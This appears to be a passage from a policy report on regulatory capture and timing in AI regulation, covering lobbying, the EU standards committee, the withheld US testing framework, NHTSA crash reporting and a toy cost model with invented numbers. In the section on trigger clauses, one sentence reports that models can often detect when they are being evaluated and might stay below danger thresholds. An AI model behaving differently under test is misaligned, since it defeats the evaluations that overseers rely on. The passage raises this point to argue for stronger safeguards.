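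### Evidence on AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and information management in nine. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Their answers are evidence of how people close to the process think influence works, but not of how often it changed a rule.

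Tran and colleagues tested one part of Wagner's theory. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture.

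This is useful evidence, but it misses some of what worried Wagner. The study excluded reports that commenters attached as appendices, where a flood of paper would probably be, and it could not count private conversations. In a 2011 study of about 90 rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner and two colleagues found that industry had roughly 170 times as many informal contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did before the agency published its proposals.

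### Capturing disclosure

A firm that must answer a regulator's questions can leave out the worst fact, as the robotaxi company Cruise did, or hide it in a mass of records. If a regulator asks for an agent's logs and the developer sends two million entries without an index, reading one percent of them at a minute each would take more than 300 hours. Requiring a set format and a sworn summary would help, and NHTSA's special order to Tesla included something like such a summary.

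Voluntary access creates a different weakness. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute need developers to supply models with the safeguards removed, so either would risk losing access to the next model if it published harsh findings. Both have exposed real flaws, and neither has admitted to softening a report to keep access, but an outsider could not easily tell if a report had been softened.

Staff also move between AI developers and the government bodies that test their models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves aren't evidence of biased testing, and governments would struggle to evaluate models without people who had built them. A precedent from vehicle safety is more worrying. Bloomberg reported in 2010 that two former NHTSA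 employees working for Toyota had helped persuade the agency to end at least four investigations into unintended acceleration.

In June 2025, NHTSA eased its crash-reporting order, giving companies more time to report crashes and requiring them to report fewer. At first this looks like a clear case of capture. Reuters had reported in December 2024 that President Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the order. Tesla opposed the order, and its cars accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the reports Reuters examined, partly because the company collects so much data from them. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump.

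However, NHTSA kept the order and its duty to report the most serious crashes, and gave plausible reasons for the changes. Two months later it opened an inquiry into Tesla's late reports. In May 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to loosen the order further, so that companies would report a crash only if the system was on within 5 seconds of impact, instead of 30. Companies would then not have to report a crash if the software shut itself off 10 seconds before impact. NHTSA proposed to renew the order unchanged. Industry and its political allies very likely influenced the 2025 decision, but the evidence for full capture is weak.

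### The withheld testing framework

Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a regulator is doing its job. The White House's framework for testing AI models before release is the main current example. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the text in August 2026 and sued on September 1. Protect Democracy also asked for the legal authority behind the framework and the names of the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

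On October 30 the government refused to release any records on its framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document from July 31 entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

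The government cited three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, covering classified material, information that another statute protects, and privileged internal documents such as drafts. The first could well apply to a threshold for hacking ability, since an attacker might learn from it what the government fears. The third is less convincing for a finished framework, because US courts have long held that an agency can't use it to hide the rules it applies. A draft executive order from May, also on the list of records, fits that exemption much better.

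The refusal is equally consistent with developers having captured the testers, a real security concern, or officials wanting freedom to favour one company over another. Outsiders cannot tell which is true. A redacted version that gave the procedure and legal authority but omitted the technical thresholds would answer most of the objection, but the government says it cannot separate out any part for release.

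### Who writes the European standards

Firms can capture a design mandate by writing its details. The EU AI Act leaves many of those details to JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which does not publish its members' employers. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who seemed to belong to the committee. Of these, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society.

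The European Commission disputes that industry dominates the committee. In its reply to a complaint from the group, it cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members.

| Committee | People counted | Industry share | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JTC 21, from public profiles | 143 | 55%, including consultants | 9% |
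| JTC 21, from the questionnaire | Not stated | Less than half | Not stated separately |
| French national committee | Not stated | More than half | 4% |
| UK national committee | 89 | More than half | 2 members |
| Dutch national committee | 52 | 58% | Not stated |

The two counts of JTC 21 are closer than they look. Corporations alone account for 38 percent of the campaign group's list, so industry's share depends on whether consultants are classed as industry or as independent experts. Consultants do not have to declare who pays them. The campaign group's count relies on what people post online and covers perhaps 70 percent of the committee, and the Commission gives no response rate for the other count.

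Who does the work may matter more than head counts. National committees decide how their delegations vote, and a company with offices in several countries can join several committees. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points, and all turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow its work and at most five write the standards.

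The best evidence of an attempt to influence the content concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within a company. According to an expert on the committee, large US technology companies pushed for the EU to adopt it as the Act's standard for quality management. But it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm could have weighed protection for the public against its own profit. The attempt failed because the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, but the argument delayed that part of the work by more than a year.

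The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25 on the group's complaint, found no maladministration. The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make the process more open. That seems about right, since industry has more influence over the first draft than anyone else, but the Commission has shown that it can refuse approval at the end.

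### Rules that suit large firms

A design rule can also be too expensive for a newcomer. Suppose every developer must build a secure testing facility for $5 million. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. The large company may sincerely support the rule and still gain from it. Size thresholds, like the $500 million in New York's reporting law, reduce this effect, but they also exempt small companies with dangerous models.

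Lobbyists may seek an exemption instead. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. Mistral, a French developer, had lobbied for lighter rules with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. The final Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption helps Mistral, but also universities and small companies that could not afford the paperwork, so it is a poor example of capture even though lobbying helped produce it.

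David Sacks's charge that Dario Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture" follows Stigler's theory. Amodei runs one of the leading developers, and the law he wants would bind its rivals too. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September that product liability should discipline developers instead of an approval system. Some supporters of regulation are suspicious of Amodei too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

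The plan could protect Anthropic. A late entrant would have to pay for evaluators and wait for officials, which would be easier for a company that already works closely with government testers. But the plan also proposes that developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This would hurt whoever is ahead, because a rival three months behind could use the time to catch up.

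The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is better evidence for the critics, because its narrow grounds for blocking a model put it closer to the weak regulation that worried the experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews than to the barriers against rivals that Stigler described. Sacks's preference deserves the same scrutiny, since he is a venture capitalist and investors in AI can profit from light regulation. On the evidence so far, Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to have someone else write the law, but a weak argument against outside testing.

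### Capture by politicians

The official in charge of the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic also helps run the White House's policy toward them. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on October 4, 2026, President Trump chose Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, and the director of national intelligence to lead the Super Intelligence Force. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but the FTC does. Curi reported that the FTC sent the two developers its demands for documents the day before the task force was due to meet.

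The arrangement has some advantages, such as letting Ferguson tell the White House how consumer law works. The FTC had begun its inquiry before the task force existed, and nobody has produced evidence that Ferguson has used the inquiry to win a policy concession.

Still, a developer that receives a 50-page demand from the FTC could reasonably wonder whether opposing the task force would make things worse. The task force could also influence the FTC, since its November advice to limit liability over cyber incidents would presumably apply to the FTC's own case. Commissioners from the other party used to be able to object to such conflicts from inside, but Trump removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Ferguson could remove most of the conflict by giving up one of his two roles in matters that concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

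Design rules give politicians more direct influence over what a model says. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, an order that Trump signed in July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order is far milder than the Chinese rule because it covers only government purchases. But someone in government has to decide which answers are neutral, and a later president could decide differently.

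### Remedies

Publication takes few resources and works best against hidden bargains. The standards bodies could list members' employers and consultants' clients, and agencies could publish their meetings with developers. But such efforts easily stall, as in the EU, where the European Commission says it holds no list of the experts' employers and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Publication also does little against a flood of documents.

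**Outside evaluators** help only if the firm does not control them. The best evidence is an experiment on 473 factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 percent of factories were breaking the limit on particulates when 59 percent were. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

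AI tests are harder to recheck than chimney emissions, and there are fewer qualified evaluators. The result is still strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as Anthropic's October draft would have allowed. Companies are also hiring their own auditors under the White House Accord.

**Whistleblower channels** address selective answers, because employees know what the company left out. Congress created a reward scheme for vehicle safety in 2015, and in 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines. The scheme pays 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects, but only if penalties exceed $1 million. Copying it into California's SB 53 would achieve little, since that law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers from retaliation,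 but mainly those whose job is to manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who happens to see an agent's logs may not qualify.

Funding can reduce an agency's dependence on the firms it oversees and help other groups take part in standard-setting. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. This money has to cover every kind of product, not just AI, and the groups have no vote. Karen Yeung and a colleague propose a bigger change in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They want the European Commission to lead the drafting of politically contested standards. That would make the drafters more accountable, but firms can lobby the Commission too.

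**Several overseers** make silence less valuable, as the $100 million example suggests, provided that they are independent and can see the same facts. Cruise's case supports this, since California suspended its permits almost a year before NHTSA's settlement. The drawback is duplication, and developers can fairly complain when three governments ask the same question in different formats. A common form would solve most of this problem without reducing the number of overseers who see the answers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would support a national crash database only if it barred states and cities from requiring their own reports. That would leave states without the reports they would need to find a pattern NHTSA had missed.

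## Choosing when to ask and when to mandate

A regulator can ask developers for information before mandating a design, or it can mandate one at once and keep asking while the rule is in force. The better order depends on how long the answers take and how much harm happens in the meantime.

### How long each instrument takes

The delay has two parts. The first is the time from when an order, agreement or legal power takes effect until the authority first receives information. The second is the time from then until the product changes.

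| Instrument | From authority to first information | From first information to a changed product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA crash-reporting order, 2021 | About 11 days | More than a year so far, for Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility |
| NHTSA special order on the Cybercab | 50 days, after an extension | No change announced by late October 2026 |
| NHTSA inquiry into Waymo and school buses | A television station's video came first | About two months |
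| FTC chatbot study | 45 days for answers; no public report after almost 15 months | The FTC cannot order a change through a study |
| UK retail banking investigation | 21 months to the final report | 17 months to the first interfaces |
| CAISI access agreements | About two months to a first joint test | One business day for the flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
| EU requests to AI developers | 22 days to the first requests | None ordered by early December 2026 |
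| US stability control standard | NHTSA's first crash study came nine years after the first sales | Eight years until all new light vehicles had it |
| EU logging duty | No inquiry needed | 40 months from the AI Act to the duty |
| EU nudification ban | No inquiry needed | Under five months from adoption to the ban |

These are single cases, so a difference of a few weeks means little. But the first answers often arrive within two months, and the change usually takes much longer. The exceptions are mostly software faults that the company was willing to fix. The nudification ban also began quickly, but most of the sites it targeted were still online when it took effect.

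A product may still have a fault after an update meant to fix it. After its November update, Waymo believed its cars performed better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining further incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, which happened after both the update and the recall.

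An authority may have a legal power before it is ready to use it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact under the AI Act, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

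Meanwhile, the models keep changing. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into one index of capability. Between August 2025 and June 2026, eight models held the record on that index, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Successive record-holders came 23 to 61 days apart, with an average of about 44 days.

A 45-day deadline for answers is therefore about as long as a record score lasts. If records have kept falling at that pace, at least ten have fallen since the FTC's chatbot study began. This comparison overstates the problem a little, because some records were trivial improvements. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. But over the ten months, the top score rose by more than 12 points, about as much as the best models without step-by-step reasoning gained in the two years to early 2025.

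### Two ways to go out of date

An order for information becomes outdated when its questions don't cover a new kind of failure. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes, so Waymo didn't have to report under it when its cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

Even so, the agency has since declined to add near-misses to the order. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that reporting them would increase the burden on companies, and that it had focused on the types of report that "have most informed its investigations". This is a sensible way to save effort on known failures, but past investigations could only draw on reports the agency was already getting, so the method is biased toward old risks. NHTSA relies on complaints and news stories to cover the rest.

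The threshold that decides which companies must answer can also become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, points out that developers now need less computing power to build a model of a given ability. A law that covers only training runs above a fixed size will therefore, over time, miss models as capable as the ones that worried its drafters. The report recommends a way to change what the threshold measures as well as its value.

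According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the working group thought training compute might, for now, be the "most attractive option" for deciding which developers to cover. Counting employees, for example, could miss a small company with a powerful model.

A mandate goes out of date when a better remedy appears and the law still requires the old one, as happened with sealed-beam headlamps. Doing nothing can also lock in a bad design. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose early protocols suited a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day.

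Researchers had warned about weak security years earlier, but officials responded to individual incidents instead of requiring structural changes. The commercial internet then inherited the flaws. Although no regulator had mandated them, they lasted because the network grew around them. The same could happen if AI agents that now work separately begin to interact in large numbers.

### An illustrative two-year model

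A simple model can show how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to mandate a design, such as isolating agents during tests, and believes the design has probability p of being right. The right design saves an amount B each year, and a wrong one saves nothing. A mandate costs c each year whether or not the design is right, and replacing a wrong design costs S. The regulator can also issue an information order, which reveals the right design after one year but fails with probability q because firms withhold what they know.

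If the regulator asks for information first, it gains nothing in the first year. In the second year, it mandates the right design if the information order worked, or its original guess if the order failed.

If the regulator mandates at once while also asking, it gains pB − c on average in the first year. The second year is the same as before, with one difference. When the order works and shows that the first design was wrong, which happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − p), the regulator must pay S to replace it. Mandating at once is therefore better when:

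pB − c > (1 − q)(1 − p)S

With B = 80, c = 10 and S = 40, if firms always answer honestly (q = 0), mandating at once is better than waiting when p is above 50/120, or about 0.42. At p = 0.3, mandating at once gains 14 in the first year but adds an expected 28 in replacement costs, so waiting is better. If half of all orders fail, the expected replacement cost falls to 14 and the two plans are equally good.

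Withholding information reduces the cost of acting early, because a regulator that never finds out it was wrong never pays to correct the mistake. Withholding still makes both plans worse, but it hurts asking first more, because that plan gives up a year of protection to get the answer.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Mandating at once wins if p is above |
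| --- | --- |
| Firms always answer (q = 0) | 0.42 |
| Half of all orders fail (q = 0.5) | 0.30 |
| Every order fails (q = 1) | 0.125 |
| Firms always answer, and replacement is cheap (S = 5) | 0.18 |
| Firms always answer, and replacement is expensive (S = 100) | 0.61 |
| Firms always answer, within three months | 0.71 |

The last row shows why the delays matter. If good answers arrive in three months, the regulator needs to be quite confident before it mandates a safeguard without asking first. It needs much less confidence to mandate a safeguard that is easy to remove, such as a limit on an agent's access to passwords, than one that requires every developer to rebuild its data centres.

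The model simplifies by assuming that asking imposes no burden, that the regulator learns nothing from a failed order, and that a year under a mandate does not show whether it works. In practice it often would, which favours acting early. The model also assumes that firms are equally candid under both plans, although a company already bound by a rule might have less to lose by answering, or more reason to exaggerate the rule's costs. The least realistic assumption is that the right design does not change during the second year. At the pace Epoch AI reported, about eight AI models would set a new record in that time.

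A regulator also has to choose the value of p itself. If it overestimates its own knowledge, it will mandate too often, and it can't detect this error from the formula.

### When the harm cannot be undone

The calculation so far assumes that a year without the right safeguard causes a loss of B and no later harm, but some harms last. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance in the first year of a disaster that causes a loss of 5,000 and that only the right design would prevent. This adds an expected loss of 50 to the year of waiting. With q = 0, the threshold drops from 0.42 to 0.29, so at p = 0.3, just above the threshold, the regulator should now mandate at once.

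The result depends heavily on the 1 percent chance. If the chance were 0.01 percent, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the threshold would hardly move. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can estimate this chance for the most extreme risks, because they see no past data to calibrate it. Their objection is fair, but it applies equally to an official who waits, since that official is implicitly assuming the chance is small.

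Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait before mandating a design. If developers build their products around the design and cannot easily abandon it, an early mistake is hard to correct. A regulator worried about permanent harm should therefore look first for safeguards it could easily withdraw later.

### Demands for evidence

How likely firms are to withhold information is also central to a dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that requiring a high standard of proof can make the proof harder to get.

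They argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A test can catch a model that insults a group much more easily than one that associates the group with worse jobs. A record without accidents can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch.

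Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did later. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, in case the documents appear in court. Without a duty to document risks, companies may never produce the evidence that a regulator is waiting for.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that governments should start demanding information from AI developers now. It separates "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. The paper accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but treats it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help produce the missing knowledge. It lists 15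 goals, including registering models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that the duties are too burdensome. They reply that leading developers had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. The second is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. They reply that evidence is meant to persuade policymakers, and that stricter rules would follow only if it did.

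Their distinction between process regulation and design mandates is not always clear. A rule that every developer must isolate its agents during tests is a design mandate and could be expensive, even though it seems to count as process regulation because it limits how developers work. The argument that process regulation is cheap is convincing for duties to document and report, but not for all rules about process.

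Bommasani and colleagues argue for gathering evidence first, although they take no position on any particular bill. They cite an international review that found clear evidence of harm from scams and privacy violations, and growing but unclear evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought large-scale harm could come within a few months, while others thought it was decades away. The strongest reason to start with disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports is that they would be useful whichever experts were right.

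The California Report on Frontier AI Policy counts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm, because nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It uses the tobacco industry as a warning that companies can distort public understanding even after the evidence is available, and therefore calls for independent checks on what firms disclose.

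Despite their titles, both papers recommend that governments start by requiring information. Casper and colleagues disagree more sharply with a 2024 article, which argued that evidence for the risks behind "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard. Some of the article's authors also worked on the California report. Casper and colleagues call its milestones "unworkably vague" and say that five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations it did not disclose. Readers should know about those affiliations, but they don't determine how much evidence a mandate needs.

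California has tried the evidence-first approach. SB 53 seeks to implement the working group's report and is "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Its reporting duty began 15 months after the veto. The report recommended that policymakers look beyond harms that have already happened, but most of the law's definition of a reportable incident requires such harm. The definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

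The FTC's chatbot study is harder to judge. MLex describes it as a different strategy for swaying lawmakers who want to restrict chatbots, at a time when efforts to block state AI laws were faltering. The study could be a way to slow the states down. But the FTC has ordered seven companies to produce evidence, and someone who only wanted delay could have just called for more research. A useful test of any call for more research is whether the person making it supports a duty to produce the evidence and will name a date for acting on it.

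### Sunset clauses and updates

Legislators can settle some of the timing in advance with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. A US agency that wants to repeal an outdated design mandate must normally justify the repeal, whereas under a sunset clause it would have to justify keeping the mandate. However, a good rule may lapse because nobody got round to renewing it, or because its opponents only had to wait for it to expire.

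NHTSA set its crash-reporting order to expire in April 2028, three years after the agency issued the current version. The order also depends on White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which was last granted on March 6, 2023, for three years. NHTSA began the renewal process two days before that approval was due to expire, and in late May 2026 it was still asking for the approval to be reinstated. If the approval lapsed that spring, a company that skipped a report may have had a defence against a fine.

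An alternative is to let an agency update the rule. NHTSA first amended its crash-reporting order about six weeks after issuing it in 2021, then again in 2023 and 2025. It now plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would give the public a formal chance to comment on the duty itself. But every later change would need the same process, so the duty would be harder to abolish and slower to update.

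Thresholds raise the same issue. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations without a new act of Parliament. In California, a state department will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The EU's method is faster, but it also gives lobbyists fewer people to persuade.

### Duties that a finding triggers

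A trigger clause sets out a duty in advance that takes effect only when a test or an incident produces a specified result. Several AI developers have made voluntary commitments of this kind. In February 2025 Anthropic warned that its next model might well need stronger safeguards against helping people make biological and other weapons. In May it added them to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for proof of danger, because it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

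The EU can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it can't require changes to a model on uncertainty alone. Anthropic's standard calls for the safeguard when the risk is uncertain. A law could use either standard, but Anthropic's is better suited to irreversible harms.

Triggers are also easy to evade if the developer runs the test. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold even if its developer is honest. It would help to set a backstop date, on which the duty would start unless the developer had shown that its model did not need the safeguard.

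The same device could discourage withholding. A company may postpone a mandate by not answering an ordinary information order. It would have much less reason to stay silent if silence started the mandate for that company. If this cut the share of failed orders in the model from one half to one tenth, asking first would lead by about 11 at p = 0.3, where the two plans had tied.

The threat would not work on every company. One that already isolated its agents might willingly accept a rule that required few changes, and keep what it knew from the regulator and its rivals.
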